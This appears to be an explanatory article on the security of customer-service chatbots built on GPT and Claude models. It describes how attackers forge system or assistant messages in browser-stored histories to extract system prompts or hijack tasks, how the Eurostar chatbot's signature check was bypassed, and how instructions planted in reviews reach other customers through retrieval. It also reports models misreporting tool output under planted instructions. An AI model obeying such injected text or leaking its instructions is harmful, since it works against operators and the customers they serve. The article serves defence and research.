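# Customer-facing chatbots built on GPT-4 and Claude and their security exposure

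## How a company puts a commercial language model in front of its customers

A customer-service chatbot is software on a company's website that answers questions in ordinary language. Since early 2023, companies have been building these chatbots on large language models, systems that write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Almost all of these companies pay to use a model from a provider, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, instead of training their own. The company's software sends text to the model and receives text back through a connection called an API. Some companies also use these models to summarise customer reviews or draft replies to them.

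The operator is the business that puts the chatbot on its site, and a visitor is anyone who can type into it, whether customer or attacker. The operator's instructions, the visitor's question and passages from the operator's website all reach the model as text, and the model relies mainly on its training to tell the instructions from the rest. GPT-4 and the early Claude models set this pattern, and better models have reduced the weakness but not eliminated it.

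### From the chat window to the model and back

A visitor to a furniture shop's website, for example, might ask the chatbot about delivery times, then ask whether the oak table seats six and where an earlier order is.

The browser sends the question to a server, which may belong to the shop or to a company that supplies chat software. The model keeps no memory between requests, so it also needs the earlier conversation. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made packages that connect a website to a model provider and supply the chat window. To provide the earlier conversation, three plugins held a connection open until the chat ended. Others stored the messages on a server or used a storage feature at OpenAI. Eight kept the record in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new question, so the visitor could rewrite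 it.

Next the software adds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Most operators start from a template. Kaya and colleagues recovered 219 system prompts from live sites running the most popular plugin. Of these, 76% were slight variations on stock templates, and 97% included an instruction to decline questions outside the chatbot's job.

The shop's catalogue is too long to include in full, so the software looks up the relevant parts. A crawler has already copied the visible text from the shop's pages, and the software has split it into passages. (In a test set-up built from a water-bottle seller's product pages, Kaya and colleagues used passages of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 300.) An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get lists that are close together. When the question about the oak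 table arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some plugins skip the search and add the whole page the visitor is viewing. Both methods copy visible text, so the request can include a customer's review of the table as well as its dimensions.

To answer the order question, the model needs a tool, which is a function that the shop's software offers it. The model outputs the tool's name and arguments, here an order number. The shop's software, not the model, then looks up the order and sends the request again with the result attached. The request now contains roughly the following pieces, each labeled with a message role that indicates to the model where the text came from.

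| Message role | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| system | operator | Serve as the shop's assistant; discuss only its furniture and orders; admit it when the information is missing |
| user | visitor, earlier | Question about delivery times |
| assistant | model, earlier | Answer giving the usual delivery time |
| user | visitor, now | Question about the oak table and the order |
| tool | shop's document store | Dimensions of the table, plus a customer's review of it |
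| assistant | model, a moment ago | Call to the order lookup, with the order number |
| tool | order system | Dispatch date and carrier |

The role labels are reliable only if the software applies them correctly. Seven of the 17 plugins put retrieved website text under the system role, which is meant for the operator.

In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with active tools among the customers of a plugin that had introduced tools only that February. The most common ready-made tools were web search (43 chatbots) and appointment booking (40), and 42 chatbots used tools their operators had defined, for jobs such as tracking orders or transferring a customer to a human.

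Operators can place filters at several points. In *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot service they tested with an Australian sports retailer. The service strips obvious personal information from the shop's documents before storing them. When a visitor asks a question, a separate classifier screens the visitor's text and the retrieved passages and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Rules in the system prompt further constrain the model. An operator can also check the reply before the server sends it to the browser for display. Most products keep a transcript in the operator's dashboard.

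### The instruction hierarchy

Message roles also determine which instructions take priority. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the system message takes priority over the user's message when instructions conflict, and the user's message takes priority over whatever a tool returns. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI uses now, which adds a developer role for the company building the application and ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. A furniture shop using OpenAI's models can therefore have its standing instructions ranked just below OpenAI's own, although people still call the shop's instructions the system prompt. Anthropic's and Google's models take a single system message at the top of the request, whereas OpenAI's accept system messages anywhere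 in the conversation.

Guo and colleagues' exact rule starts with $B_0$, the set of all possible replies, and works down the ranks. The instructions at rank $i$ define a set $C_i$ of acceptable replies. If any of these are also in $B_{i-1}$, the set left by the higher ranks, the new set is the overlap, $B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$. Otherwise, the model ignores the instructions at rank $i$, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$.

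Suppose the shop limits its chatbot to furniture and orders. If a visitor asks for answers in Spanish, the model should comply, because it can still keep to those topics. It should decline a request for a Python program, because no reply could satisfy both the request and the shop's rule.

Read literally, the rule lets even the lowest-ranked text instruct the chatbot. If a review tells it to end its answers with a compliment to another shop, and that conflicts with nothing the operator or visitor has specified, the chatbot should comply. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, is stricter about such text. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from it that instructions inside tool outputs, attachments and quoted passages count by default as information rather than as commands. "Instruction hierarchy" therefore covers two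 requirements, that the parties who may give instructions be ranked and that retrieved text have no such authority at all. The second requirement matters more for a chatbot that reads reviews.

Providers train their models to follow the instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction and a short Python script to check whether a reply obeyed it. During training, another model kept writing lower-ranking messages designed to make the trained model disobey the higher-ranking one, and rewards depended on the script's result. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a maths tutor is told not to give away answers. When the student politely asks for the solution, the trained model starts factoring the equation instead. On average across 16 tests, the training raised the share of GPT-5 Mini's replies that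 followed the higher-ranking instruction from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of those attacks still worked.

### Why one stream of text is hard to police

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's input separately so that the database can never execute the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers not to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and any distinction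 between instructions and data comes from training and formatting.

Before the model processes a request, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, with role labels marking where the roles change. Training teaches the model to give weight to those labels, but nothing in its architecture forces it to.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much weight models give to role labels. They put identical passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85%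 probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's, so style affected the result more than the labels did.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make a tool-using model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on the closed models that most shops rent. Still, the result is consistent with what outsiders can observe.

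*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions of different rank. One of its simulated settings is a retail assistant that encounters an instruction planted in a product description. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, but they kept to the user's task over instructions planted in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Models varied widely on the tool-output conflicts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.2%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 32.6% and one of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models scored 5.4%. Models that resisted conflicting user messages did not always resist planted instructions as well. For example, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against user messages and 61.2% on tool output.

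How often the models resisted planted instructions also depended on what the instructions told them to do. On average, they refused to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport the tool's output only 45.4% of the time. They did hardly better with instructions to switch language or append a line of text. This suggests that an instruction planted in a shop's product page is more likely to change what customers read than to trigger a forbidden action.

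A perfect score here doesn't prove that a model can resist attacks, because McCauley and colleagues generated their conflicts from templates, and a real attacker can keep rewording an attack. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection, and they take two forms. In direct prompt injection, a visitor types text meant to override the operator's instructions, for instance to get free programming help from the furniture chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content, such as a review or a web page, that the model reads while serving someone else.

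*Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, a 2023 MIT Technology Review article, describes an early, harmless case of indirect prompt injection. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used white text, invisible to people, on his own biography page to ask Microsoft's Bing chatbot to mention cows. GPT-4, the model behind Bing, later produced a biography noting that he had received no awards for his work with cows.

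Jailbreaking differs from injection, although that same article conflated the two, as people often did at the time. A jailbreak gets a model to break its provider's own rules, whichever website it happens on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither the businesses building on OpenAI's models nor their users can override, and gives a request for help with making a bomb as a case where safety boundaries come first. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the terms by the number of parties. Jailbreaking sets a user against the provider, while injection involves the provider, the operator and an untrusted outsider, whose request may be harmless in itself. Writing a short Python program, for example, breaks the furniture shop's rules but not OpenAI's, and the shop pays for it.

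A single attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, for example when a visitor uses a shop's chatbot to get bomb-making instructions. Definitions of prompt injection still vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. A broader definition that includes direct injection by the user is more useful to an operator, because the person in the chat window may well be the attacker.

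### Four ways to deploy, and who controls what

The request path looks alike in every shop, but different companies own the pieces.

The cheapest route is a plugin for the software that already runs the shop's website, typically WordPress. The operator opens an account with a model provider, pastes the secret key into the plugin's settings and pays for usage. The plugin runs on the operator's server and calls the provider directly. The operator is responsible for all configuration and maintenance.

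A plugin company can take over those chores. Its servers sit between the website and the model provider, and it holds the provider account, while the operator pays a subscription and works through a dashboard. Such chatbots break down less. Kaya and colleagues visited 200 sites from their list in September 2024 and found 37 chatbots that appeared on the page but didn't work. Thirty of those ran on the operator's own key, and 13 had failed because the operator had run out of quota at OpenAI. But an operator that uses a plugin company sees less of what its chatbot does. With its own key, it can read exactly what reached the model in the provider's logs. With a plugin, it generally sees only what the dashboard shows, and most of the dashboards Kaya and colleagues examined left out the retrieved passages. The service that Xie and colleagues built is similar. It hosts many small businesses on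 shared machines, so it also has to keep one shop's documents away from another's chatbot.

Larger companies tend to buy the chatbot as part of an enterprise support platform, such as Intercom, Zendesk or Salesforce, which also handles their support tickets and customer records. The platform builds the request and runs the connection to the model, while the company supplies content, settings and permissions. Kaya and colleagues left such platforms out of their study, partly because they considered them less prone to the systematic flaws they were looking for. That may be right, but they did not test it.

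In an in-house build, the operator's developers write everything up to the provider's API. They can assign each piece of text its proper role and log all of it. They can also make mistakes in any part of this work, and nobody else is there to notice them.

| Deployment | Holds the provider account | Assembles the request | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin with the operator's key | Operator | Plugin code on the operator's server | Prompt, model, content, tools, upkeep; can read the provider's logs |
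| Plugin company as intermediary | Plugin company | Plugin company's servers | Whatever the dashboard offers |
| Enterprise support platform | Usually the platform | Platform | Content, settings, permissions, terms of the contract |
| In-house build | Operator | Operator's developers | Everything except the model |

In all four arrangements, the provider trains the model and decides when to withdraw it. The operator always has some control over which content and tools the chatbot gets, and much of the damage an attack can do depends on those choices.

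### How many there are, and which models they run on

The best public count covers only plugins. Kaya and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a periodic copy of much of the public web, for traces that the 17 plugins they studied leave in a page's code. They found 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, a rise of 68%. The number of sites using intermediaries rose from 6,883 to 12,208, while the number of WordPress sites grew more slowly, from 3,534 to 5,266. About a tenth of the 2024 sites were online shops, but the list also included local governments, universities and international airports.

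A trace in the code doesn't prove that a chatbot works, and only 125 of the 200 sites in the spot check had one that answered questions. At that rate, the 2024 list includes about 6,500 working chatbots. The count also leaves out all other plugins, in-house builds and enterprise platforms. It describes the small-business end of the market as of spring 2025 and can't be generalized to big retailers.

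Nobody has measured which models these chatbots use. All 17 plugins supported OpenAI's models, and some supported only those. Anthropic's and Google's models were common alternatives. Kaya and colleagues tried to roughly identify the models behind live chatbots by asking for their knowledge cutoff dates, but gave up because many replied with dates from the operator's own documents.

The providers' retirement schedules also help narrow down which model a shop's chatbot uses. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company has switched off every Claude model up to 3.7 on its own API, the last of them, Claude 3 Haiku, on 20 April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed on 30 November. Shops that rent Claude through another cloud company can be on a different timetable. According to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, existing customers could use Claude 3 Haiku until 23 August. A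 shop that calls Anthropic directly today might use Haiku 4.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends for its old small models, or a newer model such as Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5.

OpenAI has been slower to retire the GPT-4 generation. It removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, its consumer product, in February 2026 but made no changes to the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the original GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the company's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them. The remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still work, but OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. It will shut down GPT-5, though newer, on 11 December 2026.

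A furniture shop could still be serving customers with GPT-4o this week, but if it runs a plugin on its own API key, it has to change the model setting before mid-January. Two of the broken chatbots in the 2024 spot check had failed because nobody had replaced an outdated model. Model retirements also affect the research evidence. Kaya and colleagues tested attacks on eleven models. Three of them were Claude models that Anthropic has since withdrawn from its API, and four of the five OpenAI models will be gone on 14 January.

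## Instructions typed into the chat

Anyone who opens the furniture shop's chat window can send the model text on any subject. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested three attacks that a hostile visitor might try. The first is extracting the system prompt, which providers train their models to withhold. The second is task hijacking, which means getting the chatbot to do work outside its assigned job, such as writing code at the shop's expense. The third is tool hijacking, which applies if the chatbot has tools. The attacker chooses the arguments of a tool call, for example to post a malicious link in the company's staff chat.

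How often these attempts succeed depends heavily on the message role assigned to the text. Text typed into the chat box should reach the model under the user role, and the operator's instructions take priority over it. On thousands of sites, though, a visitor could send the same text under the assistant or system role, because the software accepted whatever conversation history the browser sent.

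### What each role adds

The system role carries the operator's authority, as Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* confirms for Claude. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier replies, which a model normally treats as genuine and continues from. If the record falsely shows the shop's chatbot agreeing to help with programming, the next reply will most likely be more help with programming.

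The user role has the least authority of the three, but a visitor who can write only in that role can still gain the authority of another by imitating its style. Ye and colleagues took requests for harmful help that six OpenAI models almost always refused, and added invented reasoning that sounded like each model's private reasoning. The models complied about 60% of the time, and absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the invented reasoning but kept the argument, compliance fell from 61% to 10%. The role label was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the style. The experiments tested jailbreaks rather than attacks on a shop, but they show why correct labels reduce the risk without removing it.

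### Conversation histories that visitors could rewrite

Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, eight kept the conversation in the visitor's browser, including the role labels. None of the eight checked whether the messages the browser sent back matched the original conversation. A visitor could therefore edit the request before it left the browser to change the chatbot's earlier replies or add an exchange that never took place. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which gave the model a second set of instructions alongside the operator's system prompt, with the same label. Together, the eight plugins were on about 8,000 of the 10,417 sites in the August 2024 count.

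An attacker can defeat the instruction hierarchy without any clever wording by changing a single label so that their text is sent as a system message. The model then receives two conflicting system messages, which the training behind the hierarchy wasn't designed for. The error is in the software that lets a visitor write a system message. Training a model to follow the hierarchy more faithfully doesn't solve this, because the model is supposed to obey system messages.

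Operators were unlikely to notice the forgery because none of the affected plugins showed any sign of it in their dashboards. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had replaced it, and they left out all system messages, real and forged. With three of the eight plugins, an operator could still have found the forged messages by checking the model provider's logs.

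The provider can't easily catch the forgery either, because an invented reply looks like normal input. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the history that developers send may include assistant messages that Claude never wrote. An honest developer might use one to show the model an example of a good answer.

In Kaya and colleagues' tests, forged system messages were a danger only for chatbots running on OpenAI's models, because adding a second system message to a Claude or Gemini request usually produced an error. Anthropic has since dropped that restriction for its newer models. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, lists Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family as accepting system messages partway through a conversation. Anthropic gives these messages the same authority as the one at the start of the conversation. Operators can use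 them to update their instructions during a long chat, but an insecure plugin could now pass a visitor's forged system message to these models.

### Extracting system prompts from 300 live sites

To measure how much the flaw helped an attacker, Kaya and colleagues picked 300 random websites that used the most popular of the affected plugins. On each site, they tried three ways to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt: asking for it with the genuine greeting left in place, forging an earlier system message that told the chatbot to disclose it, and forging an earlier assistant message that did the same.

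The plain request worked on 1% of the sites. The forged system message worked on 56% and the forged assistant message on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites (73%). Most of the failures were refusals.

The researchers had no access to the real prompts, so they counted a success when a reply contained at least three sentences that looked like parts of a system prompt, such as commands to the chatbot or limits on its behaviour. A chatbot could have made these up. But 31% of the recovered prompts were exact copies of known templates, which a chatbot would be unlikely to invent, so most of the disclosures were probably real.

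The comparison overstates the effect of the role, because the forged messages were also more persuasive than the plain request. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) used only typed messages to extract the system prompts of popular custom GPTs, and succeeded in more than 80% of cases. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and share through OpenAI's store. The 1% figure therefore applies to visitors who ask naively, and a skilled visitor using only the chat box could do much better.

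Most of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered contained nothing sensitive. Operators had typically given the chatbot a name, added the company's address or contact details, told it to ask for the customer's details, or adjusted its tone. Knowing the exact instructions helps an attacker plan the next attempt, though four of the 17 plugins exposed the operator's prompt in plain text without any attack on the model. An operator would do best to assume that customers and competitors will read its system prompt, and to keep passwords, unpublished discounts and similar information out of it.

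### The same attacks under different roles

The live test couldn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the wording, so Kaya and colleagues built a simulated chatbot for a shop selling water bottles. They attacked versions of it running on 11 models: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro).

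They gave the chatbot one of three system prompts, based on what they had found on live sites:

- The weak prompt told it to act as a sales agent but set no strict limits on unrelated work. The template behind it accounted for 36% of the recovered prompts.
- The hardened prompt told it not to perform tasks unrelated to its role. Its template accounted for 33%.
- The specific prompt added an explicit ban on programming.

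For each goal, the researchers had ChatGPT help them write five versions of the attack and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. They delivered it under the system, assistant or user role. In the user-role version, the hostile instructions and the final request arrived in a single message, as they would from a visitor who can only type. The researchers counted disclosure as successful when the reply contained parts of the real system prompt, which they now had for comparison, and task hijacking as successful when the chatbot wrote a short Python program. They ran every combination ten times.

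| Goal and system prompt | System role | Assistant role | User role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure, weak prompt | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Prompt disclosure, hardened prompt | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Prompt disclosure, specific prompt | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Task hijacking, weak prompt | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Task hijacking, hardened prompt | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Task hijacking, specific prompt | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |

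The figures are average successes out of ten. The system-role column covers only the five OpenAI models, while the other two columns cover all 11, so a fair comparison of the three roles has to use OpenAI's models alone. The gap is wider among those models. Under the weak prompt, task hijacking succeeded 9.8 times from the system role, 5.2 times from the assistant role and never from the user role.

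The user-role average of 1.0 for task hijacking comes almost entirely from one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the program in all ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it once, and the other nine models never did. Kaya and colleagues put the rate at about 20% in their discussion, but their table shows 11 successes in 110 attempts. In this test, choosing a different model would have mattered more to a shop than anything else.

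Prompt hardening helped most against visitors who could only type. Under the weak prompt, typed messages extracted the system prompt in 31 of 110 attempts, 25 of them on Gemini models and six on GPT-4.1 Mini. Under the hardened prompt, none of the 110 attempts worked. Against forged messages, hardening did not reduce disclosure, and the average from the system role rose slightly, from 5.4 to 6.0. Hardening did reduce task hijacking from forged roles, and the explicit ban on programming reduced it further.

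That ban is close to a best case, though, because the prompt named the exact task the attacker wanted. A furniture shop can forbid programming, but it can't list every other task a visitor might request, such as writing an essay or translating a text. The hardened prompt is a better guide to how a chatbot would handle unforeseen requests, and forged system messages still succeeded against it about six times in ten. Neither version reliably protected against tool hijacking, so the tools themselves need limits.

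The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Neither o4-mini nor Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the system prompt in any run. GPT-4.1 never revealed it in response to a typed request, but always did in response to a forged message under either role, whichever system prompt it had. Forged system messages got GPT-4.1 Mini to write the program in all ten runs, even when the operator's prompt prohibited coding, but never got it to reveal that prompt. A shop can't assume that a model that keeps its system prompt secret will also refuse tasks outside its job.

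A zero in these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that works one time in ten will fail in all ten runs about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Zeros across all 11 models are more convincing, but they apply only to the attacks the researchers tried. The researchers did not test advanced methods or repeatedly reword their attacks in response to a model's refusals. In a smaller follow-up comparing other simple styles of attack, forging still made attacks up to about three times as successful. The well-known command to ignore all previous instructions did worst, probably because providers train their models to resist it.

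All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates don't describe the models a shop would choose today. The system role will probably keep its advantage in newer models, because providers train them to give it priority. This is helpful as long as only the operator can use that role.

### Eurostar's chatbot

In 2025, Ross Donald of the British security firm Pen Test Partners found a version of the small-business plugins' flaw in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the European mainland. The firm published the findings on 22 December.

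Eurostar had taken more precautions than the plugin makers. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a filter that screened messages for disallowed content before they reached the model. Messages that passed could receive a cryptographic signature, a code that lets the server confirm it approved the text. But the browser sent the entire conversation each time, and the server checked only the signature on the latest message. Donald could alter an earlier message, send a harmless final one, and get the altered text to the model unchecked. The chatbot then revealed its system prompt and the name of the model behind it.

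Donald also found that the chat window didn't remove unsafe code from the chatbot's replies before displaying them. The system prompt required replies in HTML, the code used to build web pages, so that the chatbot could link to help articles. Once Donald could steer the model, getting it to return other HTML was easy, and that HTML could have included a fake link or a script for the browser to run. Donald used only harmless examples, which appeared only in Donald's own chat window.

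An attacker would have needed a further step to reach another customer. The server accepted arbitrary values, even simple words, as conversation and message identifiers when it should have required the long codes it normally used. Donald suggested that an attacker might exploit this to make a malicious reply appear in that customer's chat, but did not test it.

Eurostar maintained that customers had been safe throughout. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, a spokesperson said the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data sat behind a login. The company called the chatbot an experimental service. Pen Test Partners agreed that the attack had not exposed other users' data and was more worried about what would happen if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to bookings or accounts.

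Whether these findings count as vulnerabilities is open to dispute. In *eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, a developer of the open-source chatbot testing tool Promptfoo, argued that most of them demonstrated no harm. Getting past the filter on a public help chatbot without tools only lets a visitor steer the model's text. System prompts needn't be secret, and Anthropic and xAI publish the ones for their own consumer chatbots. On this view, the unfiltered HTML was the only clear security bug, and it was minor as long as it affected only the person who caused it.

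That is a fair account of what Donald demonstrated, but it is too strict a standard for an operator deciding what to fix. The Santa Barbara simulation shows that forged history can make a chatbot do unrelated work it would otherwise refuse, and the operator pays for that work even if no customer data leaks. The flaw also remains if someone later gives the chatbot a tool, and checking the history is much cheaper before that happens.

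Reporting the problems took longer than finding them. Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar's published address for security reports on 11 June 2025 and followed up on 18 June, but received no answer to either message. On 7 July, a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, who directed them to the reporting programme they had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, had "no record" of the report. Willing quotes Donald asking how many other reports had disappeared in the changeover.

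During these exchanges, a Eurostar security executive suggested that the continued attempts to get attention could be blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email. Eurostar told City AM that it had dealt with issues "promptly", which is hard to reconcile with those dates.

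It isn't entirely clear what Eurostar repaired. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald wrote that the firm still didn't know how Eurostar had fixed the issues or whether it had fully fixed them all.

### Keeping the history intact

The simplest remedy is to store the conversation on the server and accept only the newest message from the browser. The server labels that message as the user's, whatever label the browser sent with it. A visitor can still type anything, but can't submit it labeled as the chatbot's reply or the operator's instructions.

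Some model providers can store the conversation as well. Kaya and colleagues recommend OpenAI's storage feature as one option. Anthropic is now testing something similar, in which each request after the first contains only the new messages. A stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, so a shop whose customers take longer breaks would still need its own copy.

If the record has to stay in the browser, the server can sign it with a secret key. A visitor who changes a message can't produce a matching signature without that key. The server has to check every message in the history, which Eurostar's design failed to do. It also has to check that each message belongs to this conversation and is in the right place. Otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine reply from another chat, or leave out the message in which the chatbot refused.

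Checking the whole history at once avoids these gaps. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested a method based on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. In practice, any change to the text changes the code. After each turn, the software stores the code $h(H)$ for the history $H$. When the history comes back as $H'$, it calculates $h(H')$ and rejects the history unless

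$$h(H') = h(H).$$

The stored code has to be out of the visitor's reach, or the visitor could replace it too. The method caught all 126 alterations for each model in the test and raised no false alarms. The choice of model makes no difference, because the check compares only the text and finishes before the model receives any input. Giovanny and colleagues cite another group's measurement that checks of this kind add 2% to 4% to the total running time.

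An unchecked history is also poor evidence in a dispute. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chat transcripts, considers both a user who invents earlier messages to blame a company for a wrong answer and a company that alters its own records. A copy on the shop's server protects the shop against messages invented by a customer, but the customer must still trust the shop to keep that copy accurate.

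None of these checks shows whether a message is harmless. If a visitor types a hostile instruction, the server will store it, sign it and later confirm that it is genuine. Giovanny and colleagues make the general point that a valid check proves nobody changed the text but doesn't prove the text is true.

Filters that look for hostile instructions don't reliably fill that gap, because they miss some attacks and flag some harmless messages. A customer who writes "forget what I said earlier, I meant the larger table" is overriding an instruction for a good reason. In the tests by Giovanny and colleagues, older filters that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. A more careful design, which considered where an instruction came from, blocked recognisable overrides without flagging any harmless sessions. But it failed when the researchers reworded the overrides to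 remove their usual markers, and the models accepted the attacker's false claims 47.7% to 49.5% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Giovanny and colleagues argue, in what they describe as an informal argument, that no filter outside the model can catch every such instruction without also blocking legitimate ones.

For a typed message, the shop still depends on the model's training and a system prompt with clear limits. Protecting the chat history keeps the attacker's text in the user role, where those defences worked best in the simulation.

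### What the plugin makers did

Kaya and colleagues reported the history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, with technical explanations. Four replied within three days.

By December, the maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the 8,000 affected sites, had fixed the flaw. It moved message handling to its own servers and introduced stricter default system prompts. The new prompts explicitly prohibit programming, which Kaya and colleagues suspect was a response to real abuse reported by customers.

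The maker of the second most popular product acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it, explaining that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". Its software now logs a warning when it detects a forged message, but still sends the message to the model. Workflows that need to edit messages could do so on the server, so this need doesn't justify accepting edits from any visitor's browser.

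The other six had not fixed the flaw when Kaya and colleagues published their results. It had gone unnoticed for nearly two years, even though two of the affected WordPress plugins each had more than ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The seven plugins without a complete fix were on about 5,700 websites in the April 2025 count.

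## Customer reviews and site content as a route into the chatbot

Storing the chat history on the server stops visitors from rewriting it, but a visitor can still get text into the furniture shop chatbot's input by posting a product review. The shop's software passes the review to the model when another customer asks a question. If the review contains instructions for the model, this is indirect prompt injection, and the customer asking the question plays no part in it.

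The same risk applies to all user-generated content, meaning text on a company's site that outsiders wrote. A system that summarises reviews has to read this text, but a support chatbot can do most of its work without it and often receives it only because the crawler copies everything on the page.

### From the review form to another customer's answer

Suppose someone posts a review of a shop's oak table that includes an instruction to AI systems. When the chatbot plugin's crawler next visits the product page, it discards the HTML and keeps the visible text. This removes the clearest sign that an outsider wrote part of the page, because the HTML showed where the shop's description ended and the reviews began.

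The software then cuts the text into passages regardless of who wrote what. A short review can easily end up in the same passage as the shop's own product dimensions and prices. The software indexes all the passages together.

Weeks later, a customer asks about the table's dimensions. The search matches text by meaning, regardless of who wrote it, and a review of the oak table is close in meaning to a question about it. The model then receives the planted instruction along with the dimensions. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier research on poisoned document stores in which attackers could reliably get their text retrieved for questions they had chosen in advance.

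Some plugins copy the whole page a visitor is viewing instead of using an index, so a planted review can take effect as soon as the shop publishes it. An index takes longer to pick up the review, but if the shop later deletes the review from the page, the copy stays in the index until the software refreshes it.

This persistence makes a planted review more dangerous than a typed message. A visitor who types a hostile instruction normally affects only their own conversation, but Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. An attacker can also plant the review without opening the chat window.

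Defences that check only the chat also miss the attack. The customer's question is harmless, so a filter on typed messages has no reason to block it, and signing the chat history doesn't help because the history is genuine. The operator may not find the cause afterwards. Of the 15 plugins that collected outsiders' text in Kaya and colleagues' tests, only two showed the retrieved passages in their dashboards. With the other 13, the operator would see only an ordinary question and a strange answer.

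### What the plugins collected and how they labelled it

To find out what the crawlers picked up, Kaya and colleagues installed all 17 plugins on a test website and filled it with product pages from popular online shops. Fifteen of the plugins consistently collected outsiders' text along with the shop's own, and none of them kept the two apart.

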